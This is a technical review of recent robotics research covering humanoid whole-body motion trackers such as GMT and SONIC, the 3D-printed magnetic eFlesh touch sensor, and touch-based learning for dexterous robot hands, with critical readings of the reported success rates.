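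3. A student learned from the teacher, using the last 25 sets of sensor readings. Its output was 15 target positions, 12 for the legs and 3 for the waist.

The suggested angles helped most with controlling height, which depends on several leg joints moving together. In simulation, a standing robot's height error was 1.5 centimetres with them and 11.7 without. The robot could bend forward by 1.57 radians (a right angle), although its waist motor alone allows only about 0.52. It could also crouch to 0.4 metres, below the 0.5 to 0.8 metre range used in training. However, the suggested angles were based on both feet being on the ground. When the robot walked, they made velocity tracking slightly worse, with an error of 0.178 metres per second compared with 0.154 without them.

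AMO was also the first controller in this series for which the group reported success rates on useful tasks with a physical robot. The researchers collected 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each task and used imitation learning to train a separate policy that sent commands to AMO. In ten trials of carrying a paper bag to another table, the robot succeeded 8 times at picking up the bag, 8 times at moving and 9 times at placing it. In ten trials of throwing away a bottle, it succeeded 7 times at picking up the bottle and all 10 times at placing it.

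They called the bag result near-perfect, but it looks weaker when the task is judged as a whole. More placements than pick-ups succeeded, so they must have scored the stages separately. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all three is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9$, or about 58%. In the hardest demonstration, the robot lifted two baskets from near the floor onto a shelf. They described one successful run of this task and gave no success rate.

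The design's calculation for the arms doesn't factor in how the body is moving, so the robot cannot swing its arms to catch its balance as a person would.

### Learning the rare movements

*GMT* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the last paper in the series, returned to using one policy to copy whole-body movements. The researchers wanted the policy to cover kicks, spins and squats as well as walking, which dominates the recordings. They trained it for the G1 on 8,925 clips, about 33 hours, after removing motions that the robot could not perform.

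GMT cuts long recordings into pieces of up to ten seconds and trains the robot more often on the difficult ones, because random sampling would spend most of the training on easy walking. Each piece starts at level 10, and its level falls by 1% every time the simulated robot completes it, reaching the minimum of 1 after about 230 completions. As the level falls, a smaller error is enough to end the attempt.

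Once a piece reaches level 1, its sampling weight depends on the largest position error:

$$s = \left(\min\left(\frac{\text{error}}{0.15},\, 1\right)\right)^5$$

A piece with an error of 0.15 has a weight of 1. A piece with half that error has a weight of $0.5^5$, or about 0.03, so the policy trains on it about one thirty-second as often.

The teacher policy has several expert networks and a gating network that sets the weight of each expert's action. On a clip that went from standing to kicking to walking backwards, the weights shifted as the movement changed. The teacher also receives about two seconds of the upcoming motion, so it can prepare for a kick before the leg has to rise. The student receives a history of 20 sets of readings and again outputs 23 target joint positions.

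On one test library, GMT's average position error was 42.1 millimetres, compared with 50.3 for ExBody2 trained on the same clips. On a second library, which contains more dynamic motion, the errors were 45.2 and 58.4. (ExBody2's own paper reported about 100 millimetres, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it came from a different library and different training data.) Removing both of the GMT paper's main ideas, the experts and the selective practice, raised GMT's error on the second library to 52.3. Removing the next frame of motion from the inputs, while keeping the two-second preview, had a larger effect, raising the error to 61.2.

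These comparisons were between simulated teacher policies, which can't run on a physical robot. Chen and colleagues also tested the student, and its position error was almost the same as the teacher's. Its velocity error was 11% higher on the first library, which makes sense because velocity is one of the things the student has to infer.

They showed the physical G1 dancing, kicking a ball and walking in a crouch, but did not report its tracking errors. To prepare the policy for hardware, they varied the simulated robot's mass by up to 3 kg and its motor strength by 20%, and gave it random pushes. GMT could not roll on the ground or get up after a fall, and they did not design it for slopes or stairs.

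### What more data and computing added

GMT took about four days to train on a single consumer graphics card. Nvidia researchers then tried the same task at a far larger scale. In *SONIC*, published in *Science Robotics*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for the G1 on 611 hours of motion, using 128 graphics processors for a week. Pinto, Wang and Cheng did not co-write the paper, but several HOVER authors did.

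SONIC converts a desired movement from a robot, a person or a headset into a short numerical code, and a second network turns the code into joint targets. Luo and colleagues used Pinto's asymmetric method and cited his paper. Their critic received the robot's true speed and exact body position, while the actor received only noisy sensor readings and the motion command. This let them skip the separate student stage that Wang's group had used.

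Larger networks tracked unfamiliar motions better. In simulation, the smallest network, with 1.2 million parameters, tracked 98.0% of them, and the largest, with 42 million, tracked 99.6%, reducing failures by four-fifths. The average position error fell by only 14%, from 27.7 to 23.8 millimetres. In a different simulator, the largest network succeeded 98.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% for BeyondMimic, an earlier tracker. SONIC also succeeded more often than GMT, another tracker. But the trackers had learned from different recordings, so SONIC's advantage could come from better design, more data or both.

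On the physical robot, SONIC completed 123 of 124 motions. The average error was 25.7 millimetres, but the feet were off by 53.7 millimetres, nearly twice as much as in simulation. A motion counted as completed if the body, hands and feet stayed within 25 centimetres of the right height, so a robot could pass and still end up in the wrong place. The researchers had removed stair climbing and sitting from the training data.

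In *Humanoid Generative Pre-Training for Zero-Shot Motion Tracking*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on 2 billion frames of motion, up from about 100 million for SONIC.

Scale has not removed the need for better training methods, however. *EGM* (2025) argues that designs with many expert networks tend to neglect features common to all motions, such as keeping balance, so it adds experts for them. *Extreme-RGMT* (2026) still describes making one policy handle very fast movements and changes of contact without losing its range as a key challenge.

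### From tracking to useful work

A motion tracker reproduces movements chosen by another system. To clear a cup, the robot must also find it, decide how to move and notice if it slips. To test SONIC on tasks like this, Luo and colleagues connected it to a vision-language-action model they trained on teleoperated demonstrations. They counted an attempt as a success only if the robot completed the whole task.

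| Task for the physical G1 | Demonstrations | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an apple on a plate | 300 | 20 | 90% |
| Pick up a carrot | 3,900, shared across 13 objects | 20 | 75% |
| Open a bin with a foot pedal | 200 | 10 | 70% |
| Put a drill in a box and carry it to a shelf | 300 | 10 | 70% |
| Pick up a can, open the bin with a foot and throw it in | 1,000 | 10 | 60% |

These tasks are impressive for a humanoid, since the last one requires holding a can while standing on one leg. But the same controller tracked over 99% of motions on the same model of robot. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so 6 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

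The tracker still made a large difference. When the vision-language-action model produced explicit body poses instead of SONIC's codes, success fell from 60% to zero on the can task and from 70% to 20% on the pedal task. The researchers think that small errors in an explicit pose grow into large tracking failures, while the codes are easier to learn and mostly represent movements the controller can perform. A good whole-body controller therefore seems necessary for this kind of work, but not sufficient.

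Other researchers are changing what the higher-level model has to supply. In *SP-HLM* (2026), it predicts only a few important body positions, then a motion generator fills in the rest and a tracker carries out the movement. *PGMT* (2026) works on adding perception, which GMT lacked, to the tracker. Even with a low tracking error, a movement may not look right. *Beyond Kinematic Tracking* (2026) argues that the usual objectives don't prioritize what makes a motion expressive, the quality ExBody set out to copy, and trains small corrections to restore it.

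Contact with people is a more serious problem for a household robot. Training rewards a tracker for returning to the recorded pose, so the robot tends to push back if someone blocks its arm. *Compliant GMT* (2026) describes existing general trackers as stiff and warns that they can behave unsafely when disturbed. Its method adjusts the target motion in response to outside forces so that the robot gives way. ExBody's H1 held hands and danced with a person in 2024, but that was a demonstration, not a safety test. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that SONIC lacks any formal treatment of safety and may lose its balance in very dynamic motions.

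## How does the eFlesh touch sensor work, and how well?

Cameras and joint readings give a robot little information about how hard it is pressing. When a hand closes around a paper cup, the fingers hide the points of contact, and the cup may buckle or slide before the camera image changes. eFlesh, a soft 3D-printed sensor from Pinto's group at NYU, detects contact from the movement of magnets inside it. Some company directories and news reports wrongly credit it to ARI.

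### Who developed it

*eFlesh* (Pattabiraman, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented the sensor in June 2025, a month after Pinto and Wang founded ARI. All six authors, including Pinto, listed NYU as their affiliation. Venkatesh Pattabiraman and Pinto conceived the project, and Pattabiraman led it and built the prototypes. Honda, Microsoft, Hyundai, the US National Science Foundation and the US Navy's research office funded the work. The paper does not mention ARI and declares no competing interests. The project almost certainly began before the company existed, given how many experiments the paper contains.

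The researchers released the design files and software openly, so ARI could have printed eFlesh sensors without leaving a public trace. There is no public evidence that it did, or that it developed the sensor further. The closest hint is that ARI advertised for a headset engineer to display the robot's contacts with objects. But a robot can estimate contact from the load on its motors, without a touch sensor.

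Wang's university laboratory used eFlesh in two papers from May and June 2026. Both papers list his affiliation as UC San Diego, and neither lists ARI. The two founders therefore knew the sensor well, which makes it plausible that ARI uses it but doesn't establish that it does.

### How pressure becomes a measurement

Pressing on eFlesh bends a lattice of thin plastic beams. Four magnets inside the lattice move with it, and a circuit board below them measures how the magnetic field changes. The board has five magnetometers, each measuring the field along three perpendicular axes, so every reading has 15 numbers.

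The field of a small magnet weakens roughly with the cube of the distance $d$:

$$B \propto \frac{1}{d^3}$$

If a magnet 10 millimetres above a chip moves down by 1 millimetre, the field at the chip grows by a factor of $(10/9)^3$, or about 1.37. The formula is only a rough guide at this distance because eFlesh's magnets are nearly 10 millimetres wide. A push along the surface moves the magnets sideways and changes the direction of the field at each chip. The sensor can therefore detect shear, the force along its surface, as well as the normal force pressing straight into it. Shear matters because an object about to slip pulls along the fingertips before it moves.

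Working backwards from the 15 numbers to the contact is hard, because all four magnets move at once and the lattice bends unevenly. Pattabiraman and colleagues trained a small neural network to do it from examples with known answers:

$$f_\phi(\Delta \mathbf{B}) = (x, y, z), \qquad \Delta \mathbf{B} \in \mathbb{R}^{15}$$

Here $\Delta \mathbf{B}$ is the change in the 15 field readings, $x$ and $y$ are the contact's position, $z$ is its depth, and $\phi$ is the network's roughly 19,000 adjustable parameters. Training took less than five minutes on one graphics card. Separate networks estimated force. A robot policy doesn't need either estimate, since it can take the 15 readings directly and learn how to use them for the task.

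### How to build one

The standard eFlesh block measures 40 × 40 × 24 millimetres. It has three layers of 25 cells, each an 8-millimetre cube of beams, and a hobbyist's 3D printer makes it from a flexible plastic filament. The printer pauses just before it closes four pouches in the middle layer. A person presses a magnet into each pouch, and the printer seals them in. The circuit board goes into a slot afterwards. The manual work takes less than five minutes, and the magnets cost less than $5.

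To make a different shape, the user supplies a computer model of the part. The software fills a box around the part with lattice cells and cuts away everything outside the part's convex hull, the tightest surface that encloses it without curving inwards. The researchers made a fingertip and a foot for a four-legged robot this way, but the method would fill in the hollow of a cupped palm.

The user also chooses the lattice's stiffness. Thicker beams or smaller cells make it stiffer, so a given force moves the magnets less and light touches are harder to detect. But a stiffer lattice can take more force before it is fully compressed, so the sensor can measure a wider range of forces.

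Stiffness can also vary with depth. In the standard block, the middle layer is 1.5 times as stiff as the bottom layer, and the top layer is twice as stiff. Suppose the three layers act like springs stacked on top of each other. The same force passes through all of them, so they compress in the ratio $1 : 0.67 : 0.5$. The magnets sit halfway up the middle layer and move by

$$\frac{1 + 0.33}{1 + 0.67 + 0.5} \approx 62\%$$

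of the distance the surface moves. In a uniform block they would move by 50%. Pattabiraman and colleagues did measure a stronger signal from a graded block than from a uniform one at low and medium compression.

eFlesh's developers defined sensitivity as the smallest force whose signal is six times the sensor's resting noise. A graded block detected 0.04 newtons, about the weight of a 4-gram object, while a much stiffer uniform block needed 0.23 newtons. A higher stiffness setting reliably gives a stiffer sensor, but the actual stiffness may differ from the setting because the design method assumes small deformations and the magnets stiffen the block.

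### ReSkin, AnySkin and cameras

eFlesh is the third in a series of magnetic sensors. Raunaq Bhirangi, the last author of the eFlesh paper, developed ReSkin in 2021 with Abhinav Gupta, who had worked with both Pinto and Wang at Carnegie Mellon, and two others. It is a rubbery sheet containing magnetic particles. Meta AI's *ReSkin*, the company's own account of the sensor, describes a way to calibrate it without measuring forces. Of three contact points, the two that are closest together should give the most similar signals, and a network can learn from that rule. The same page quotes Pinto calling robust touch sensing a significant bottleneck in robotics, so Meta was interested in this line of research, and in his views on it, years before it bought ARI.

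AnySkin followed in 2024, with Pinto and Pattabiraman among its authors. Bhirangi describes it as building on ReSkin. It also uses a sheet of magnetised rubber, but one that is easy to replace when it wears out. According to *TacGELLO* (2026), a paper on a remote-control device that signals contact to its operator, AnySkin has five three-axis magnetometers, so it outputs 15 numbers, as eFlesh does. The main difference is the material above the chips. AnySkin's magnetic particles produce a weak field, so the touch surface has to be close to the chips and the signal is easy to disturb. Magnetising the particles also takes special equipment. eFlesh's solid magnets are far stronger, and anyone can buy them. AnySkin needed 0.64 newtons to register a touch, 16 times as much as the graded eFlesh block.

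In camera-based sensors, a small camera films the inside of a soft gel, and software works out the contact from the way the gel deforms. *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared six touch sensors, including eFlesh and a camera-based model from the company Daimon. The Daimon sensor produced an image of 320 × 240 points and cost $965, while eFlesh measured at five points and cost $35. Camera-based sensors are also bulky and hard to fit to unusual shapes, because the camera has to sit some distance behind the gel.

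### How accurately it measures position, force and slip

To test how well eFlesh locates a contact, Pattabiraman and colleagues had a robot arm press a 6-millimetre-wide rounded tip into the block at every point of a 30 × 30 grid with 1-millimetre spacing. Each press went to a random depth between 0.2 and 4.2 millimetres. The arm covered the grid five times, making 4,500 presses in total. The researchers trained the network on the first four passes and tested it on the fifth.

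The root-mean-square error on the last pass, an average that gives large misses more weight, was 0.5 millimetres for position and 0.16 millimetres for depth. Mixing all five passes and holding out presses at random lowered the errors to 0.4 and 0.12 millimetres. Soft sensors change slowly with use, so the stricter test on the last pass is closer to how a robot would use one. The errors also stayed low on a second sensor that the network had not trained on. But every press used the same tip and made only one contact, and a network that outputs one position cannot represent two contacts at once.

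In the normal-force test, the arm pressed a flat plate onto the sensor while a scale underneath recorded the true value. Over a range of 0 to 30 newtons, the error was 0.27 newtons, about the weight of 28 grams, and never exceeded 1 newton. That is accurate enough to tell a light grip from a firm one, but the error is large for handling something as delicate as an egg yolk or a soft berry.

In the shear test, a gripper with eFlesh on both fingertips held a foam stick and pushed it down against the scale with up to 17.5 newtons of force. The sensor's error was 0.12 newtons. The scale measured only the downward push, so the test covers shear in little more than one direction.

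The slip test used a different robot, a wheeled Hello Robot Stretch. A person slowly tugged objects in its grip for one or two seconds, and an annotator watched the videos and labelled each sequence "force" or "no-force". The researchers used a short moving window of the signal to calculate how strong the sideways field was, how much the signal changed and how much it varied. They used these statistics to train a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. After training on 30 everyday objects, with four recordings of each, the classifier was right 95% of the time on 20 new objects.

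This is a good result for such a simple classifier, but the labels recorded whether someone was pulling on the object, not whether it had begun to slide. A robot can use a pull as an early warning, though it would still need to distinguish pulls that will end in a slip from those its grip can withstand, such as the weight of a full cup.

### Does touch improve a robot's work?

Pattabiraman and colleagues then used imitation learning to train policies for four tasks on an arm with a two-fingered gripper. Four cameras filmed each task, and both fingertips had eFlesh sensors. For each task, they trained one policy that used only the cameras and one that also used the touch readings, then ran each policy 30 times.

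| Task | Demonstrations | Successes with cameras only | Successes with cameras and eFlesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB cable | 36 | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Insert a power plug | 48 | 14 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Erase a whiteboard | 24 | 17 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Swipe a card | 32 | 19 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

Over all four tasks, the success rate rose from 50% to 91%.

The failures help explain the gain. Without touch, the robot pushed down as soon as the USB cable met the socket, whether or not the two lined up. With touch, it moved the cable around until the sensor detected the right contact and then pushed. On the whiteboard, the policy without touch sometimes started wiping before the eraser reached the board and sometimes kept pressing after contact. Even with touch, the policy sometimes pushed the two-pronged plug down against the hole meant for the ground pin.

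Thirty trials leave some uncertainty. If the robot succeeds in a fraction $\hat{p}$ of $n$ trials, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For USB insertion, 10 successes in 30 give a range of 19% to 51%, and 25 in 30 give 66% to 93%. The ranges do not overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. The size of the improvement is much less certain, since the counts are compatible with anything from about 25 to 67 percentage points. The card-swiping result is the weakest of the four, with ranges that overlap slightly (46% to 78% and 74% to 97%).

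These intervals account only for chance variation between trials. In every trial, the robot started with the object already in its grip, and the target (a socket, board or card reader) came from the same setup as in training. The results therefore show that touch helped a robot finish a precise movement it had practised, but not how well it would do with a new socket in another room.

### Magnets that disturb other magnets

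A magnetometer measures the total magnetic field, so holding a phone near the sensor changes the reading, just as pressing on it does. Pattabiraman and colleagues moved a phone, an earphone case, pliers, scissors and other household objects around eFlesh. The largest disturbance was smaller than the signal from pressing the surface in by 1 millimetre. Interference of that size hardly matters for a firm grip, but it could hide a very light touch.

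Other eFlesh sensors are a bigger problem because they contain strong magnets, and a robot hand needs several sensors close together. When all four magnets in a neighbouring sensor pointed the same way, they produced a false signal as large as the signal from pressing the surface through up to half its range.

The researchers' solution was to turn alternate magnets upside down. Far from the sensor, the four magnets are almost equally distant, so the fields of the two that point up nearly cancel the fields of the two that point down. The cancellation improves with distance. For four identical magnets at the corners of a square, the field falls off as

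$$B_{\text{aligned}} \propto \frac{1}{d^3}, \qquad B_{\text{alternating}} \propto \frac{1}{d^5}$$

so doubling the distance divides the first by 8 and the second by 32. Close to the sensor, each chip is much nearer to some magnets than to others, so little cancels and the sensor still works.

According to Pattabiraman and colleagues, this weakened the field outside the sensor by a factor of about 100. The largest false signal from a neighbour was then equivalent to a force of less than 0.2 newtons. In AnySkin, a neighbour could produce a signal more than 20 times as large as that of the strongest real touch. But 0.2 newtons is still five times the lightest touch the graded block can detect, so two sensors side by side may not reach their full sensitivity.

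Alternating the magnets reduces the field a sensor gives off, but it doesn't shield the sensor's own chips from a phone or a motor. The researchers warned that eFlesh might still have trouble near power equipment or computer servers, and they suggested shielding as future work. Designers of other magnetic sensors are trying similar remedies, with partial success so far. *Bio-Skin-Palm* (2026) presents a sensor for a robot's palm in which an added layer reduced the errors from a nearby magnet by about a third.

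### Tests in Wang's laboratory

The most useful outside tests are only partly independent, because they come from Wang's group. Wang is the last author of both papers, and Zorin and colleagues thank Pattabiraman for discussions and sensor samples. But they had no obvious reason to favour eFlesh over the five other sensors they compared.

A soft, grippy fingertip can improve a robot's grasp even if its sensor is switched off. To account for this, Zorin and colleagues trained each pair of policies on the same recordings, made with the same fingertips, but removed the touch readings for one policy. In *TactX*, Park, Bhadang and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for eFlesh and two other sensors.

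| Task | Tested by | Cameras only | Cameras and eFlesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can of unknown weight | Zorin and colleagues | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Insert a plug | Zorin and colleagues | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Turn a container on a table | Zorin and colleagues | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pick up and place an object | Park and colleagues | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The same, with the object in a new colour | Park and colleagues | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
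| Insert a plug | Park and colleagues | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wipe a board | Park and colleagues | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reorient an object | Park and colleagues | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Touch helped in every row, and most with inserting and wiping, as it had at NYU. A change from 3 to 7 successes in 10 could easily be luck by itself, since a gap at least that large would appear about 18% of the time if touch made no difference. But the gain for inserting a plug was nearly the same in two sets of experiments, which makes luck less likely.

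Other sensors matched eFlesh on some tasks in tests by Zorin and colleagues. A $27 contact microphone, which picks up vibrations, also raised plug insertion to 7 of 10. A $5 pressure pad that outputs a single number matched eFlesh at turning the container, and the $965 Daimon sensor scored 7 of 10. Zorin and colleagues concluded that getting the right physical signal mattered more on these tasks than getting a detailed one, but that finer work might still benefit from a detailed sensor.

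The camera-only scores also varied so much that the gains are hard to compare. In Park and colleagues' wiping test, a robot with fingertips made from FlexiTac, a flexible pressure-sensing pad, succeeded 9 times in 10 without using touch, while the robot with eFlesh succeeded 6 times in 10 with touch. The largest gain in the table therefore partly reflects a very low camera-only score. The researchers recorded separate demonstrations for each sensor, and differences between those recordings or the fingertip surfaces may explain the gap.

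Zorin and colleagues found that, among policies that used only cameras, those with grippy, soft fingertips did better at moving the can (81% against 63%) but worse at turning the container (35% against 60%), because the fingers tended to lift it or hold it too firmly to turn. Adding touch sensing removed most of the disadvantage in turning.

### Moving a skill to another sensor

A policy trained on eFlesh readings takes 15 numbers per finger as input. If the robot gets a different sensor, the old demonstrations become much less useful. Park and colleagues tried to solve this by converting every sensor's readings into a common format of 16 numbers.

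The researchers put two different sensors on opposite fingers of a gripper and had it grasp 10 simple printed shapes, about 2,670 grasps in all. Both sensors touched the same object at the same moment, so the researchers could train one network per sensor to give matching outputs for matching contacts. The training also required those outputs to keep enough detail to reconstruct either sensor's original reading. The researchers then trained policies on these shared outputs with one sensor and ran the policies with another, without further training.

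The average success rate over all tasks and pairs of sensors was 45.9%, compared with 27.5% for policies that used only cameras. A policy trained with eFlesh and run with Daimon inserted the plug in 6.0 of 10 trials on average, compared with 3.7 for the camera-only policy, but it did worse at reorienting an object (5.0 against 7.0). Policies trained with eFlesh and run with FlexiTac did badly at most tasks. Park and colleagues suspect that a policy trained on the few numbers eFlesh outputs never learns to use FlexiTac's finer detail. A company that collected all its touch data with eFlesh could therefore have trouble if it later switched to a more detailed sensor.

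### Drift, wear and coverage

Zorin and colleagues pressed each sensor 60 times over an hour, for 30 seconds at a time. eFlesh reached 90% of its maximum reading in about 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.13 for Daimon, but eFlesh's readings drifted steadily. Zorin and colleagues suggested that a different lattice might fix the drift. *Visible Touch* (2026), which uses another magnetic sensor, takes a simpler approach and subtracts the sensor's resting reading at the start of each trial. This is a partial remedy because it corrects a shift in the baseline, but not a change in how strongly the sensor responds to a given force.

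Replacing a worn sensor introduces another error. Pattabiraman and colleagues found that signals varied by less than 5% across three eFlesh blocks they had made separately, but the largest variation corresponded to almost 1 newton, more than three times the 0.27-newton error they reported for force. A robot that has to apply an exact force would probably need to recalibrate, though a policy that reacts to the pattern of a touch might not be affected.

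Nobody has published a long wear test of eFlesh. *OpenTac* (2026), which presents a customisable pressure-sensing skin without magnets, reports a test of 10 hours of continuous pressing, in which the readings rose for two hours and then settled. A developer of a competing sensor told the British research agency ARIA that wear is one of the main reasons sensors fail outside the laboratory (*Giving robot hands a sense of slip*, ARIA, 2026). He also said that the field had not settled on which type of sensor to use, and *FlexiTac* (2026), the paper on the flexible pad, makes the same point.

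A household humanoid also needs to feel contact on its arms and body, where people are likely to bump into it. NYU's researchers fitted eFlesh to an arm sleeve, but the standard block, at 24 millimetres thick, is bulky for covering a whole body. *ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Tsinghua University, instead covers parts of a Unitree G1 with thin pressure-sensing fabric. A reflex moves the robot away from an unexpected contact within 10 milliseconds, and delaying the reflex by 20 milliseconds more than doubled the impulse of the collision. eFlesh takes a reading every 10 milliseconds, but the NYU policies used only one reading in ten, so a new contact could go unnoticed for a tenth of a second.

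## How did the founders teach robot hands to handle objects?

A simple gripper mostly opens and closes. The Allegro Hand, which both founders' laboratories used, has four fingers and 16 joints, and a policy has to set every joint several times a second. Wang's group mainly trained such hands in simulation, while Pinto's group mainly used touch readings from physical sensors. Both groups also built their own hands.

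### Why fingers are harder than a gripper

Robot hands are hard to control partly because they have many joints and partly because their fingers keep making and breaking contact with the object. To turn a cup in its hand, a robot has to lift one finger, move it and put it back while the other fingers hold the cup. Each time a finger touches or leaves the cup, the forces on the cup change abruptly. Four fingertips that can each be touching the cup or not give $2^4 = 16$ combinations, and a movement that is safe in one may drop the cup in another.

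The fingers also hide the object from the camera. In *Dexterity from Touch*, Guzey, Evans and colleagues (2023) found that this kept a policy relying on a camera from ever opening a bottle or separating two stacked cups.

### Learning from video and depth

Wang's group first looked for a cheaper way to collect demonstrations than putting a person in a headset and motion-capture glove. For *DexMV*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used two depth cameras to film people moving, pouring and placing objects, collecting about 100 demonstrations an hour. Software estimated the position of the hand and the object in each frame. The researchers then mapped the movement onto a simulated five-fingered hand with 30 degrees of freedom.

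Matching only the fingertips lost the way the fingers bent, and some of them passed through the object. The researchers therefore matched ten vectors, which ran from the palm to the fingertips and to the middle segments of the fingers:

$$\min_{q_t} \sum_i \lVert v_i^{\text{human}} - v_i^{\text{robot}}(q_t) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert q_t - q_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

Here $q_t$ is the robot's set of joint angles at time $t$, and the $\alpha$ term penalizes sudden jumps between frames. They supplied the missing motor commands by fitting a smooth curve through the joint angles and calculating the torques that would produce it.

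They used these demonstrations to guide reinforcement learning instead of copying them, because the reconstructed movements were imperfect. The combination solved tasks that reinforcement learning alone could not. But the hand was simulated, and the simulator gave the policy the object's exact position. *DexCast* (2026) still describes a similar weakness in methods that reconstruct hand and object motion from video. Researchers either test them only in simulation or replay the simulated movements on a robot, which then can't respond to what it sees.

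In *DexPoint*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced the exact position with a point cloud, a set of 3D points measured by one depth camera. The camera often missed the fingers, so the researchers used the joint angles to calculate where each finger was and added points on its surface. This method works the same way for a simulated hand and a physical one.

They also used simulated contacts in the reward. The policy earned a bonus only when the thumb and more than one finger touched the object, and earned nothing for lifting without that contact. This discouraged it from getting stuck with the back of the hand against the object. The policy never received the contact information, so the physical hand needed no touch sensors.

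In simulation, a policy trained on ten bottles grasped unfamiliar bottles 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a policy trained on one. For cans, the figures were 68% and 63%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The researchers also used their policies, without any real-world training, to control a physical Allegro Hand as it grasped objects and opened doors with lever handles. Neither task required the hand to keep shifting its fingers around an object it was already holding.

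### Turning an object by touch alone

In *Rotating without Seeing*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2023) addressed that problem and removed the camera. They attached 16 force-sensing pads, which cost about $12 each, to the palm, finger segments and fingertips of an Allegro Hand. Each pad reported only whether something was touching it. The researchers chose this simple signal because the size of a simulated force is hard to match to a real sensor's reading, while the presence of contact is much easier to match.

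Ten times a second, the policy received the 16 joint angles, the 16 touch signals, its previous joint targets and the axis to turn the object around. It also received the three previous sets of these inputs, so it had 0.4 seconds of data. It output a small change to each joint target, and the system blended 80% of that change with 20% of the previous one to keep the fingers moving smoothly.

The reward at each step was

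$$r = 20\,r_{\text{rot}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{vel}} + r_{\text{fall}} + 0.0003\,(r_{\text{work}} + r_{\text{torque}}) + 0.1\,r_{\text{dist}}$$

The rotation term $r_{\text{rot}}$ was the angle the object turned during the step, capped at 0.157 radians (9 degrees), so it could add at most 3.14 points. Dropping the object subtracted 50 points, as much as the policy could gain from about 1.6 seconds of turning at the capped speed. The other terms penalised a fast-moving object and wasted motor effort, and rewarded keeping the fingertips close to the object. Yin and colleagues measured the angle directly because the simulator's rotation-speed readings were noisy, and policies trained on them could learn to make the object vibrate in place.

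They trained the policy by reinforcement learning on 8,192 simulated hands at once. As in Pinto's asymmetric method, only the critic received the object's true position and the contact forces. To prepare for the physical hand, the researchers varied:

- the object's mass, from 0.2 to 0.6 kg, and its size, by 5%
- friction, over a tenfold range
- the stiffness of the motor control, by about a third
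- the touch signals, which arrived late at random and missed 10% of contacts.

They also adjusted the simulated motors until they responded like the real ones, a step they considered crucial.

The physical tests used ten objects. Five were simple shapes like those in training, and the other five were a tomato, an apple, an orange, a soup can and a rubber duck. For each method, the researchers trained three policies separately and gave each policy 30 seconds per object.

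| Method | Average turns, familiar objects | Average turns, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| On/off touch | 3.43 | 2.48 |
| Touch with measured force | 1.72 | 1.28 |
| Replay of successful simulated movements | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| No touch sensors | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The policy that received measured forces had more information but turned the objects only about half as far. It had learned from simulated forces that did not match the real ones, so its result supports the researchers' reason for simplifying the signal.

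The results on unfamiliar objects are good, but four of the five were roughly round or cylindrical, like many of the training shapes. The duck was a better test of a new shape, and the hand turned it 1.42 times on average, compared with 4.25 for the soup can. The averages are rough because they come from only three policies per object.

Both groups of sensors mattered. The full system turned a block 4.91 times, but a policy trained without the fingertip sensors managed 0.17 turns and one without the palm sensors 0.42. (The paper also reports a test with all the sensors switched off after training, but its figures are identical to those for the policy that never had touch, so they may be a copying mistake.)

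This hand could keep an object turning but not stop at a chosen orientation by itself. It also dropped objects sooner when turning them around the other two axes, probably because it had no sensors on the sides of its fingers. *AnyRotate* (2024) later used touch to keep an object turning while the hand itself rotated, which changes the direction of gravity relative to the hand.

### Learning touch from play

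Pinto's group kept the detailed touch data that Wang's group had discarded. The Allegro Hand in *Dexterity from Touch* had 15 touch pads, each with 16 sensing points that measured force in three directions, so every reading contained 720 numbers. Guzey and colleagues considered such sensors too difficult to simulate, and they could not practically collect thousands of physical demonstrations.

Their method, T-Dex, began with 2.5 hours of play, in which an operator remotely controlled the hand to grasp, pinch and push objects without a set goal. The data included failures. The researchers arranged each touch reading as a small image, made two slightly different copies by blurring and cropping it, and trained a network to predict its description of one copy from the other. This taught the network to summarise a touch while ignoring small differences, without anyone having to label the data.

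For each new task, the operator then recorded six successful demonstrations, which lasted less than ten minutes in total. Collecting them took up to half an hour because the operator could not feel what the hand touched and often failed. At every step, T-Dex looked for the recorded moment $i$ most similar to the current one and repeated the action taken then:

$$i^* = \arg\min_i \left( \frac{d_{\text{image}}(t,i)}{D_{\text{image}}} + \frac{d_{\text{touch}}(t,i)}{D_{\text{touch}}} \right)$$

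Each $d$ is the difference between two summaries, and each $D$ is the largest such difference in the recordings, which gives vision and touch equal weight.

| Task | Camera only | Touch only | Both, without play data | Both, with play data (T-Dex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a joystick | 40% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Separate stacked cups | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Separate stacked bowls | 20% | 20% | 30% | 70% |
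| Open a book | 50% | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Open a bottle | 0% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Average | 22% | 28% | 48% | 76% |

A version that used motor load instead of touch sensors averaged 38%. Behaviour cloning failed every time, which is unsurprising with six demonstrations.

The hand could not find the book using touch alone. When the policy relied only on the camera, it sometimes picked a recorded moment that looked right but in which the hand was not yet touching the bottle. Adding the camera to touch did not improve overall results for the bottle, where touch alone did as well as T-Dex.

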